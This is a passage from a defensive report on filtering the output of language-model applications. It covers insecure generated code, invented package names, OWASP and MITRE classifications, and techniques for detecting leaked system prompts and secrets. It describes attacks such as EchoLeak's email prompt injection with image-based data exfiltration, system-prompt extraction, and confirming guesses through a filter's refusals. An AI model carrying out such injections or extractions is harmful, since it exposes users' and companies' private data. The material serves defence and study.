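| Software displayed it unsafely | 4 |
| A parser or dispatcher mishandled it | 3 |

Most reported flaws in AI software are therefore ordinary bugs that an output filter would never encounter. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) likewise found mostly familiar weaknesses in GitHub's security advisories, led by code injection, command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data. But 21 of the 41 flaws (51.2%) were rated critical, which makes sense because nearly half of the 41 let model output run as code. The count also understates the problem in private products, because public databases mostly record flaws in software that people install themselves.

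AI agents are not yet good at repairing these flaws. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agent and model. In 16 of them, the agent fixed nothing in at least one of three categories: generated queries, tool actions and unsafe display. However, each of these categories contains only four to seven flaws.

### Insecure code written for developers

When a coding assistant writes a program, the code doesn't have to run immediately, and the developer may read it first. The danger is that the code works but contains a weakness that an attacker finds after release. This can happen without any attacker influencing the model.

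*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on three sets of programming tasks. On one set, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test. On another, which required complete web applications, attacks succeeded against 41% of the working programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models. The researchers chose tasks that tend to produce vulnerable code, so the rates for everyday programming are probably lower.

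A filter can look for such weaknesses with static analysis, which examines code without running it. Meta's CodeShield does this as part of LlamaFirewall, a set of protections for AI agents that Meta uses in its own products, according to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). CodeShield checks code in seven languages for more than 50 types of weakness. A quick first scan sends anything suspicious to a more thorough one, which takes about 300 milliseconds. In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, an assistant copies a database query built by joining pieces of text, CodeShield rejects it, and the assistant tries again until it writes a parameterised query.

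Two numbers describe how well such a scanner works:

precision = insecure programs flagged / all programs flagged

recall = insecure programs flagged / all insecure programs

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that CodeShield's detector had 96% precision and 79% recall on 50 hand-labelled pieces of code per language. False alarms were rare, but the detector missed about one insecure sample in five. Meta says of the database example that unsafe code "never lands", but that is too strong given the missed samples.

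Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) reported a lower figure in *STELP*, where CodeShield blocked 68% of the unsafe samples and allowed 93% of the safe ones. They were promoting a rival tool, and 90 of their 470 unsafe samples were infinite loops or deadlocks, which a scanner for security weaknesses may not check for. Their own tool blocked every unsafe sample and allowed 98% of the safe ones. It permits only a chosen subset of Python, so it is better suited to short scripts that an agent runs immediately than to a developer's full program.

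Lunghi and colleagues found that the choice of test matters even more. They ran two widely used scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on working programs and compared the warnings with separate security checks. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

| Set of tasks | Programs that were insecure | Programs flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
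| BaxBench | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

The scanners flagged almost all the insecure programs in RiskyPy, but its tasks were selected to trigger warnings from these scanners. The scanners also flagged so many secure programs there that a flagged program was only slightly more likely to be insecure (47.6%) than any working program (45.5%). On SecEvalPlus, they missed about 96% of the insecure programs. Many weaknesses, such as a missing check on whether a user may see a record, have no recognisable pattern in the code.

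These results are for other scanners, so they don't contradict CodeShield's 79%, but they are a good reason not to expect that figure on different code. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) raises similar doubts after a manual review of 1,080 generated samples. Human experts disagree too, and the two who labelled 50 RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues agreed on only 33.

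Scanner warnings can also lead a model to break its own code. The web applications in BaxBench had to accept connections from other computers, which the scanner Semgrep flags as risky. When Lunghi and colleagues passed this warning to the models, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. The warnings helped DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, where the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. But the share was almost as high, at 63.5%, when the model was asked to criticise and revise its own code without a scanner.

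### Invented packages

Generated code can also lead developers to install malware. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes invent package names, and attackers can then register those names for their malware.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. In a shorter account, *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) report that about 45% of the invented names came back every time they repeated the same question. An attacker can therefore find out which names are worth registering.

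Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The open model in the group did as well as the others. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so a single malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' products.

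Churilov also measured how often somebody registers these names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had appeared in the registries about six months later. At least one of them carried malware, and most of the others contained files that Churilov did not inspect. The list of 104 names had accidentally been public during that time. Those names were no more likely to appear than the rest, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

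A filter can look up each package name in the registry and flag any that don't exist. By Churilov's count, this would catch about 99% of the invented names. But as Spracklen and colleagues point out, it fails once an attacker has registered the name, the only case where the developer installs malware. The filter can also flag real packages, because some Python packages are imported under a different name from the one in the registry. Churilov had to remove 26 names from an earlier list of shared inventions for this reason.

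Giving the model information about real packages before it answers reduces how often it invents them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this cut the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, some of them very small. One method that changed how the models chose each word raised the rate to 32.3%. Spracklen and colleagues got a bigger reduction, of more than 80%, by training a model further on examples without invented packages, but its code became noticeably worse.

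A company can protect itself better by keeping a list of packages it has reviewed. The filter then holds any install command for an unlisted package until a person has checked it. This delays developers who need a package that isn't listed, but it also works against malicious packages that already exist.

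## How do these failures map onto OWASP's improper output handling category?

Improper output handling is OWASP's term for failing to check or neutralise a model's output before other software uses it. It covers scripts, queries and commands that a model writes, as well as images that a chat window fetches automatically. Disclosed prompts and leaked personal data come under other entries in OWASP's list, so this category covers only some of the failures that an output filter is meant to catch.

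OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free advice on software security. It is not a regulator or a standards body, and its lists have no legal force. But as Respan points out, auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, so a company that sells a chatbot may have to explain how it handles each entry. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a public body, also cites OWASP when it warns organisations never to run a model's output automatically.

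### Three editions, three numbers

OWASP first listed the risk in 2023 as LLM02, Insecure Output Handling. In the 2025 edition, published in November 2024, it changed the name to Improper Output Handling and moved the risk to fifth place. The 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) released on August 3, keeps that name but puts the risk in tenth and last place. Each entry's number is also its rank, so the numbers change whenever the order does:

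| Risk, by its 2026 name | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Excessive Agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Misinformation | LLM09, as Overreliance | LLM09 | LLM07 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | not listed | LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage | LLM08 |
| Improper Output Handling | LLM02, as Insecure Output Handling | LLM05 | LLM10 |

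A number is therefore ambiguous without its year. An auditor who finds "LLM02" in an old test report could mistake a warning about unsafe output for one about leaked data. Some press accounts also get the 2026 numbers wrong. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports the fall to tenth place but still labels the entry LLM06, while SC Media gives the correct order.

In the 2025 edition, OWASP defines the risk as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs" of a model before they reach other components. OWASP's original entry, *LLM02*, used the same definition under an older name and number, but gave only two common examples: output that goes straight into a shell or code evaluator, and script or Markdown that a browser interprets. The 2025 edition added database queries, file paths and email templates, and recommended encoding the output differently for each destination.

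The 2026 edition adds three items. Invicti lists two: terminals and code editors that act on control sequences, and chat windows or other programs that automatically fetch outside content named in a response. Respan reports the third, insecure code that assistants write for developers.

Two of these failures had appeared in earlier editions as example scenarios. In 2023 OWASP described a website summariser that encoded private data and sent it to an attacker's server. OWASP did not explain how the data got out, so a developer could easily have read the scenario as a warning about models with internet access and overlooked the risk from a chat window that loads images. Another scenario, in the 2025 edition, mentioned insecure generated code and invented software packages.

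According to Respan, OWASP put insecure code in this entry because adding narrow new categories would have fragmented the list. The drawback is that one entry now covers problems that need quite different fixes. Output encoding stops a script in a chat reply from running, but it doesn't help when a program doesn't check who may read a record.

### Which entry covers which failure

The table gives the closest 2026 entry for each kind of failure. Where OWASP doesn't name the exact case, the placement follows from its definitions.

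| Failure | 2026 entry |
|---|---|
| A response reveals the system prompt, tool descriptions or retrieved policy text | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure |
| Someone reconstructs the system prompt from ordinary replies | LLM08 |
| A response reveals a password or access key | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure, plus LLM08 if the key was in hidden context |
| A response reveals personal details, another customer's records or private text from training | LLM02 |
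| Private data reaches an unauthorised tool, reasoning trace or log | LLM02 |
| A shared index returns another organisation's documents | LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, plus LLM02 if the data gets out |
| A chat window fetches an image whose address contains private data | LLM10 Improper Output Handling, plus LLM02 for the lost data |
| A browser, database, shell, template engine or terminal acts on what the model wrote | LLM10 |
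| A file path or web address from the model reaches private files or servers | LLM10 |
| A coding assistant writes insecure code | LLM10 |
| A coding assistant recommends a package that doesn't exist | LLM10, plus LLM07 Misinformation |
| A tampered chat template adds an attacker's link to answers | LLM04 Supply Chain |

An answer that recommends a phishing page is harder to classify, but it fits OWASP's misinformation entry better than improper output handling. The misinformation entry covers misleading output that is credible enough to influence someone's decision. No component has mishandled the link, which works as any link should. If the link's URL also contains private data, LLM02 and LLM10 apply as well.

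In the reply about Maya's lamp, the sentence about the £25 credit comes under LLM08, the neighbour's phone number under LLM02, and the hidden image and the script under LLM10. A filter built from the LLM10 entry alone would stop the image and the script, but Maya would still see the credit rule and the neighbour's number.

Much of the advice under LLM10 has nothing to do with filtering. Parameterised queries and a Content Security Policy, for example, work without inspecting the response. A filter vendor that advertises "LLM10 coverage" could therefore be leaving out the more reliable defences.

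The table omits prompt injection (LLM01) because it is usually the cause of these failures. The planted delivery note made the model write the image and the script, but the harm depended on the chat window loading the image and running the script. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, likewise describes prompt injection as an attack that works against many weaknesses. Some of the failures, such as insecure generated code, can occur without injection.

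### EchoLeak under several entries

EchoLeak, the attack that took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with one email, involved at least three OWASP entries. The instructions in the email were a prompt injection (LLM01). Copilot then put internal data into an image address, making the result a disclosure of sensitive information (LLM02). The image got past the link filter and the browser fetched it automatically, a behavior now named in LLM10.

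LLM09 arguably also applies. The researchers wrote the email so that Copilot's search would match it to common questions, and Respan's summary of LLM09 treats search as a security boundary wherever it determines what the model sees. But LLM09 mainly concerns attacks that exploit how similarity search works, and EchoLeak would have been harmless if the retrieved email had contained no instructions.

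The OWASP entry a company files a failure under affects which team is assigned the repair. EchoLeak will probably go to the team that trains the injection classifier if it is filed under prompt injection, and to the team that builds the chat window if it is filed under LLM10. The chat window was the better place to stop this leak because the classifier had so little information to work with.

OWASP's list for language-model applications covers a model that is one component of a program. A separate list, published in December 2025, covers agents that use tools, keep memories and trigger further actions. OWASP advises developers to read both. Both lists are relevant to a filter that inspects tool calls, since the same call can be a model's output and an agent's action.

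### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

Earlier editions ranked the risks by a vote among practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also compared the vote with incident records. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 of them, about 86%, as detailed enough to categorize. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

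The project leaders gave the incidents less weight than the vote because one noisy year of data could otherwise overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The incidents' weight of one quarter was still enough to move an entry when the two rankings differed widely. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh because it ranked near the top in the incident data but near the bottom in the vote.

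Voters, by contrast, ranked prompt injection first, but by incident count alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work so hard to stop injections that few clean cases reach public databases.

That is plausible, but the count can't confirm it. The number would also be low if few attackers had tried, or if databases classified injections by the damage they caused. MITRE gives some support to the last possibility, noting that many reported prompt injection flaws look like ordinary injection flaws in which the hostile text arrives through a model. There is also a risk that readers will take a high count for misinformation as proof of danger and a low count for prompt injection as proof of good defences.

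### Why output handling fell to tenth

Improper output handling fell further in OWASP's ranking than any other entry, although its scope grew. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell because "everything above it got more urgent", not because output handling had become safe. Invicti gives the same explanation.

This accounts for only part of the fall. Three risks that ranked below output handling in 2025 rose above it: excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs), unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing power and money) and misinformation. Those moves alone would have put output handling eighth. It finished tenth because hidden context exposure and vector and embedding weaknesses also overtook it, even though each dropped a place. Hidden context exposure may have gained support from its wider scope, but the scope of the vector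 entry did not change. Output handling must have scored lower relative to these two than before, whether in the vote, the incident record or both. Neither Patel nor Invicti gives the separate scores that would show which.

TechFeed gives a different reason, that prompt injection and data leaks between systems came to dominate recorded incidents. OWASP's result contradicts the claim about prompt injection, because prompt injection would not have made the top ten if ranked by incidents alone.

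Patel and Invicti therefore have the better-supported explanation, though an incomplete one. Neither explanation is evidence that fewer applications mishandle output than in 2025.

### What the incident counts cannot show

Nobody can turn the number of reported flaws into a rate without knowing how many applications put model output into a web page. The number of incidents for a risk can also rise simply because more companies have started using the affected feature.

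The records also include flaws that may not have caused harm, although Patel describes the incident data as showing what has caused real-world harm. Vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry in one, and Microsoft says it affected no customers. The records can also miss harm, because an attack on a company's private chatbot can hurt people without leaving a public record.

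Incidents are also hard to categorize. One like EchoLeak fits several entries, so the totals depend on whether the people classifying it may choose more than one entry and, if not, which they prefer. Output handling flaws are especially easy to file elsewhere, because a model-written script in a web page looks like any other cross-site scripting flaw.

A count also gives equal weight to minor and serious flaws. About half of the flaws that Ma and colleagues traced to a model's output were critical. A developer whose application runs code from a model has good reason to rank output handling near the top of their own list, whatever its rank in the general list.

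### Matching entries in MITRE's CWE

MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of the mistakes that make software vulnerable. OWASP's list helps companies decide which risks to worry about, while each CWE number identifies a type of fault that programmers have to repair.

The obvious match is CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output. It applies when a product doesn't adequately check that a model's output complies with its "security, content, or privacy policy". In effect, it describes a missing or inadequate output filter. It is broader than OWASP's category because it includes leaked personal data and offensive text. Its suggested remedies include separate components that monitor the output, and tools that compare texts by meaning to recognise reworded matches.

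However, MITRE discourages analysts from using CWE-1426 to classify real vulnerabilities. A working group wrote the entry in June and July 2024 and chose to publish it quickly and add to it later. MITRE says people often misinterpret it and asks them to look first for a better-known underlying weakness. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists only three vulnerabilities under this number. One is a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code that let an attacker bypass a security feature. Ma and colleagues found 41 flaws that depended on a model, so the low count reflects MITRE's advice more than the rarity of the problem.

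The better-known weaknesses match the sinks closely:

| What the model's output does | CWE entry |
|---|---|
| Puts a script into a web page | CWE-79, cross-site scripting |
| Adds a command in a shell | CWE-78, OS command injection |
| Runs in a code evaluator | CWE-94, code injection, or the narrower CWE-95 |
| Runs as an expression in a template engine | CWE-1336, template injection |
| Names a file outside the permitted folder | CWE-22, path traversal |
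| Makes a server request an internal address | CWE-918, server-side request forgery |
| Reaches another component without the encoding it needs | CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping of output |

All of these appear in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a list that MITRE added to the catalogue in April 2026. Only four of its 17 weaknesses are specific to AI. The other 13 are common in all kinds of software, which fits what Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found for web vulnerabilities. SQL injection (CWE-89) is not on the list, although databases ran the model's query in seven of the flaws that Ma and colleagues studied.

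The list also includes faults that an output filter can't repair. One is a missing permission check, CWE-862, which could let a search return a neighbour's order. Another is software that runs with more privileges than it needs, CWE-250, which MITRE also calls "Excessive Agency".

A company should record which version of CWE it used, as it should with OWASP's numbers. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced CWE 5.0 on October 28, with major changes to 1,179 entries.

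### Matching techniques in MITRE's ATLAS

MITRE also publishes *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. One of these, LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), covers Markdown exfiltration (the leak through automatically loaded images) and the same leak through HTML tags.

Three other MITRE techniques match the leaks. System Prompt (AML.T0069.002) covers extracting the developer's instructions and is part of a broader technique for learning how a model is set up. LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) covers private data that an attacker gets from training text, connected sources or other users. RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) covers passwords that a company accidentally included in the documents its assistant searches.

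ATLAS describes actions, so it can be used to break an incident into steps. In EchoLeak, writing a long email that Copilot would retrieve was Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066), and the image was LLM Response Rendering. The instruction never to mention the email comes close to LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067), in which an attacker alters links, citations or other parts of an answer to avoid suspicion. These steps are more useful to an investigator than a single OWASP number, because a defence could have stopped the attack at any of them.

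ATLAS also grades how well established each technique is. It rates LLM Response Rendering as "demonstrated", above "feasible" but below "realized", the grade for techniques attackers have used in real incidents. This fits EchoLeak, which researchers demonstrated before any known attack. But the grade depends on public reports, as OWASP's incident counts do, and victims have little to report when an image leaks their data without a click.

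ATLAS is less useful for choosing a defence. MITRE's companion catalogue of countermeasures, D3FEND, connects attacks to defences through objects such as files and network traffic, but its page for this technique, *LLM Response Rendering*, does not yet link the technique to any such objects.

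## How does a filter recognise a leaked prompt, secret or personal detail?

A filter can recognise leaked text by comparing the response with a copy of what must stay hidden, or by looking for suspicious kinds of text, such as anything formatted like a card number. Comparison causes fewer false alarms, but it works only for text the application has on file. Methods range from a plain string search to a statistical test that needs the model's own probabilities.

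### Exact matching

The simplest method searches each response for every secret on a list. Developers usually standardise both texts first, for instance by lowercasing them and removing spaces and hyphens, so that "AB12-CD34" matches "ab12cd34". The program that Deep and colleagues used to score leaks ignores capitalisation and looks for three planted secrets and any run of seven or more words from the system prompt. It takes milliseconds per response. A secret counts six times as much as a phrase because a model can't produce a unique string by chance, while words like "be helpful" could appear in any reply.

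Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, add a step for disguised secrets. Their program removes everything except letters and digits, searches for the secret, then decodes any Base64 text and searches again. The program needs a separate decoder for each additional disguise.

Long random strings almost never cause false alarms, but short secrets do. A search for the PIN 2026 would match every mention of the year.

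Storing a list of secrets for the filter to check is risky, because anyone who steals the list has them all. A developer can instead store a hash of each secret, a value computed from the secret that nobody can convert back into it. The filter then hashes every stretch of the response that is the same length as a secret and looks for a match among the stored hashes. This protects only long secrets, since a thief could hash all 10,000 four-digit PINs in an instant and see which one matches.

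### N-gram overlap

Most of what leaks from a system prompt is ordinary prose. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports leaks in 1,064 of 1,200 public applications. Every leaked prompt contained working instructions, but only 1.6% contained access keys or similar secrets, so a filter that searched only for credentials would have missed nearly all of these leaks.

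To find copied prose, a filter can look for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The overlap is the share of the prompt's n-grams that also appear in the reply:

overlap = |Gₙ(prompt) ∩ Gₙ(reply)| / |Gₙ(prompt)|

Here Gₙ is the set of n-grams in a text. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested a strict version in which the service returned an empty reply if the output and the prompt shared any sequence of five words.

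Suppose the lamp shop's entire system prompt is this:

```
Customers who complain twice may receive a £25 credit. Do not mention it unprompted.
```

The prompt has 14 words, and so ten runs of five words. Now take three possible replies:

- Quotation: "Good news: customers who complain twice may receive a £25 credit."
- Paraphrase: "If you complain a second time, we can give you £25."
- Harmless: "Customers who order twice may receive a discount code."

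| Reply | Single words (n = 1) | Runs of three (n = 3) | Runs of five (n = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 9/14 = 64% | 7/12 = 58% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Paraphrase | 3/14 = 21% | 0/12 = 0% | 0/10 = 0% |
| Harmless | 6/14 = 43% | 2/12 = 17% | 0/10 = 0% |

A filter that matches runs of five words catches the quotation and passes the harmless reply at any threshold up to 50%. It misses the paraphrase at every threshold, although the paraphrase gives away the same offer. Counting single words doesn't help, because the harmless reply then scores twice as high as the paraphrase, so any threshold low enough to block the paraphrase would also block the harmless reply.

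The choice of threshold also depends on the length of the prompt. In a 2,000-word prompt, the same quotation would contain only 5 of the 1,996 five-word runs, or 0.25%. The 90% threshold that Zhang and colleagues used to score their attacks would miss the quotation even in the short prompt, because the longest common subsequence covers only nine of the 14 words. That threshold tests whether an attacker has almost the whole prompt, but a shop can lose money if one sentence leaks. A filter should therefore count shared runs or compare the reply with each sentence of the prompt separately.

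This check takes little computation because the filter stores the prompt's five-word runs once and then needs only 296 lookups for a 300-word reply. False alarms come mostly from stock phrases and from text the assistant is supposed to repeat, such as the returns policy. The developer can remove these from the list or use longer runs, though longer runs miss more short quotations.

*Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) measured the same weakness with retrieved documents, using a filter that withheld replies more than 95% similar to the source text. On one small model answering medical questions, the filter cut successful word-for-word extraction from 97.0% to zero, but extraction by paraphrase only from 65.4% to 43.0%.

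### Canary tokens

A canary token is a unique string that a developer plants in hidden context so that its appearance in a response proves a leak. The filter only needs to search for this string, however long the prompt is.

A model may reproduce the string with a small mistake. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, handles this in two steps. Its 28-character canary serves to detect models that have trained on the test's questions, but the same matching would work for a system prompt. The first step ignores capitals and extra spaces and looks for an exact copy. The second slides a window along the text and computes

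similarity = 1 − edits / length

where "edits" is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. It flags a similarity of 0.85 or more, which for 28 characters allows up to four edits.

False alarms are very unlikely with a string this long, but misses are common. In the reply about Maya's lamp, the model copied one sentence, so a canary elsewhere in the prompt would not have appeared. A model that paraphrases or translates its instructions may also drop a meaningless string. The developer can plant several canaries, one in each section of the prompt or in each confidential document. The prompt may still leak without any of them appearing, but one that does appear shows which section or document leaked.

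### Patterns, checksums and randomness

Card numbers and access keys have recognisable formats, so a filter can look for them without a list of known values. Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, which a pattern can describe exactly. But a pattern for 16 digits in a row also matches 16-digit order numbers and tracking codes.

Payment card numbers include a checksum that lets the filter remove most of these false matches. Starting from the right, the filter doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. For example, 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that payment companies publish for testing, passes with a total of 30. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes.

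Some keys have no fixed prefix, but they look random. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by character i. A string of eight identical letters scores 0 bits, "lampshade" scores about 2.9, and a 32-character string with no repeats scores 5. The measure is unreliable for short strings, because nine characters can't score above 3.2 bits even if they are random. It also flags harmless random-looking text, such as file fingerprints, and misses passwords made from ordinary words.

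Feng and Stiller's experiment shows that matching shape alone can catch every leaked code but also raise many false alarms. They trained language models on invented 16-character codes and collected 26,854 replies to attempts to extract them. One detector flagged any reply with 16 consecutive characters from the codes' alphabet. It flagged 11,400 replies, including all 6,426 that contained the right code. The other 4,974 contained text with the right shape but the wrong value, so only 56% of the alarms were real. That share ranged from 45% to 82% across models. An application that holds the real codes, or their hashes, could have dismissed the false alarms by checking for an exact match.

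### Named-entity recognition

Names and street addresses have no fixed format or checksum. Named-entity recognition finds them with a small model trained on labelled examples to identify people, places and organisations from the surrounding words. For example, "Rose" is probably a person in "Rose will deliver your lamp", but "rose" is a colour in "the rose lamp".

Microsoft Presidio, an open-source toolkit for finding personal data, combines such a model with patterns and checksums. Each of its recognisers returns the type and location of any detail it finds, with a confidence score. Nearby words can raise the score, so a row of digits can score higher after "phone" than it would alone. The developer sets a minimum score, and a separate component masks, replaces or encrypts the details that meet it.

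This takes more computing than a string search but far less than a call to a large language model. The recogniser can mistake a product for a person, so a shop's filter might blank out the name in "O'Neill lamp". The recogniser can also miss names that were rare in its training text, and it needs a suitable model for each language. A correctly identified personal detail may not be a leak, so the application still has to supply the details that Maya is allowed to see.

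### Similarity of meaning

To catch a paraphrase, a filter can compare meanings. An embedding model turns the prompt and the reply into vectors a and b, and the filter measures the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A filter can compare the system prompt with a reply by using a small model to turn each into a vector, then computing the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The result is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. The filter computes the prompt's vector once, so checking each reply takes one run of the model.

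In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) tested this method as an alternative to their own. It did much better than telling the model to keep its prompt secret, but it failed to match a French translation of the prompt to the original because the embedding model had learned mainly from English text. A multilingual embedding model would help.

Similarity to the prompt is an unreliable sign of a leak because good answers resemble the prompt too. A single leaked sentence also barely changes the vector for a long answer. Comparing sentence by sentence makes the leak stand out more, but gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm.

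### A second model as judge

A second language model can check whether a response leaks anything. Sahu and colleagues gave such a model the system prompt, the user's message and the reply, and told it to answer "leakage" or "no leakage". Even a hint that could help someone reconstruct the prompt counted as leakage. The researchers then compared a random sample of the model's answers with human reviewers' labels.

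A judge can check for leaks without being given the secret, but it then has much less information. Feng and Stiller asked one model whether a reply revealed or encoded the confidential code that the user had requested, without telling it the code. Such a judge can't tell a real code from an invented one. Two small choices in their set-up could also let leaks through. The judge read only the first 1,000 characters of each reply, so it could not catch a leak further down, and the program treated any verdict that did not begin with "yes" as safe.

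Judging is the most flexible of these methods and usually the slowest, since every response needs another model call, often with the full system prompt attached. The judge can also give different verdicts on similar cases. An attacker may have influenced the reply it reads, which could therefore contain instructions aimed at the judge. Deep and colleagues point out that, by contrast, no wording can change how a substring check works.

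### PromptKeeper's statistical test

PromptKeeper avoids comparing texts altogether. As a model writes, it gives each possible next token a probability. When it copies its system prompt, the next token should be easy to predict, because the original is in its context. PromptKeeper averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the n tokens of the reply:

M = (1/n) Σ log Pr(tokenᵢ | system prompt, question, earlier tokens)

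To learn which values of M suggest a leak, the developer first collects two sets of sample replies. The model writes one set without the system prompt, so those replies can't reveal it. It writes the other with the prompt in place, in answer to extraction requests in many languages. PromptKeeper fits a bell curve to the values of M in each set. For a live reply, it then calculates

Λ = g_leak(M) / g_safe(M)

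where g_leak(M) and g_safe(M) are the heights of the two curves at that value. A high Λ means that the reply looks more like the leaking samples. The model produces the probabilities while writing, so the test needs no second run.

The developer sets the cutoff for Λ by choosing α, the share of leaking replies the test may miss. Jiang and colleagues mostly used 0.05, which should catch 95% of leaks if live replies resemble the samples. Choosing α doesn't limit how many harmless replies the test flags, which depends on how much the two curves overlap.

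#### Replacing the reply

When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it has the model answer again using a dummy prompt of the same length and language that contains only generic instructions. Jiang and colleagues explain that a refusal would be worse because an attacker can ask the model to repeat a guess about its instructions. If the filter blocks only correct guesses, each refusal confirms that the guess was correct.

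A filter that blocks a response when it detects a leak can confirm an attacker's guess. One demonstration used an email assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. With a version of PromptKeeper that returned nothing after an alarm, the assistant repeated wrong guesses but gave no response when the guess was close to 100. With a version that answered from a dummy prompt instead, it repeated every guess, right or wrong. Any filter that answers a match with a stock apology has the same weakness. This matters for short secrets such as a word limit or a PIN, but nobody can guess a long random key this way.

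#### Test results

Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on 79 real system prompts. The table shows how closely the prompt an attacker recovered matched the real one in meaning on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. "Ordinary questions" refers to output2prompt, the method that reconstructs a prompt from normal replies. Scores run from −100 to 100, and lower is better for the defender.

| Defence | Extraction requests | Ordinary questions |
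|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Instruction not to disclose the prompt | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Rewriting suspicious questions | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Similarity of meaning, then a new reply | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt at all | 73.2 | 83.0 |

The last row is the realistic minimum, because even unrelated texts score fairly high on this scale. PromptKeeper reached that minimum against extraction requests and closed about three quarters of the gap against ordinary questions. The second result is surprising for an output filter, since replies to ordinary questions don't quote the prompt. But PromptKeeper can achieve it only by replacing some normal answers with the generic ones that the developer wrote the prompt to avoid. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how well the replies still followed the prompt, and concluded that PromptKeeper struck a better balance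 than the alternatives.

Yang and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with 50 other prompts, a wider range of attacks and about 5,000 harmless questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, PromptKeeper's leak score was 5.9 out of 10, within the 5.6 to 7.1 range of four defences that only add instructions to the prompt. It did much better on two other models, scoring about 2.5 while those defences scored 5.3 or more. But the usefulness of its replies fell to 4.0 to 5.6 out of 10, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 for the added instructions. Yang and colleagues explain that real applications get open-ended questions, and the harmless answers vary so much in probability that many look like leaks.

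They were promoting their own defence, but their explanation fits the test's design, because α controls only the misses. A developer should therefore measure false alarms on the product's own conversations before relying on PromptKeeper.

The method needs probabilities that many commercial services don't reveal, so it suits companies that run their own models. The two curves also apply to only one prompt. If the prompt changes with every question, as it does when the application adds retrieved documents, the developer would have to fit new curves each time. Jiang and colleagues suggest preparing curves in advance for a fixed set of prompt templates, or estimating the probabilities with a smaller model.

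### Why most alarms can be false

A filter that performs well in tests can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real leaks are rare. Suppose that one response in 10,000 contains a leak, and that the filter catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. In a million responses:

- 100 contain a leak, and the filter catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 9,999 of them.

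The filter raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, or 0.94%. In general, if π is the share of responses that leak, r the share of leaks caught and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

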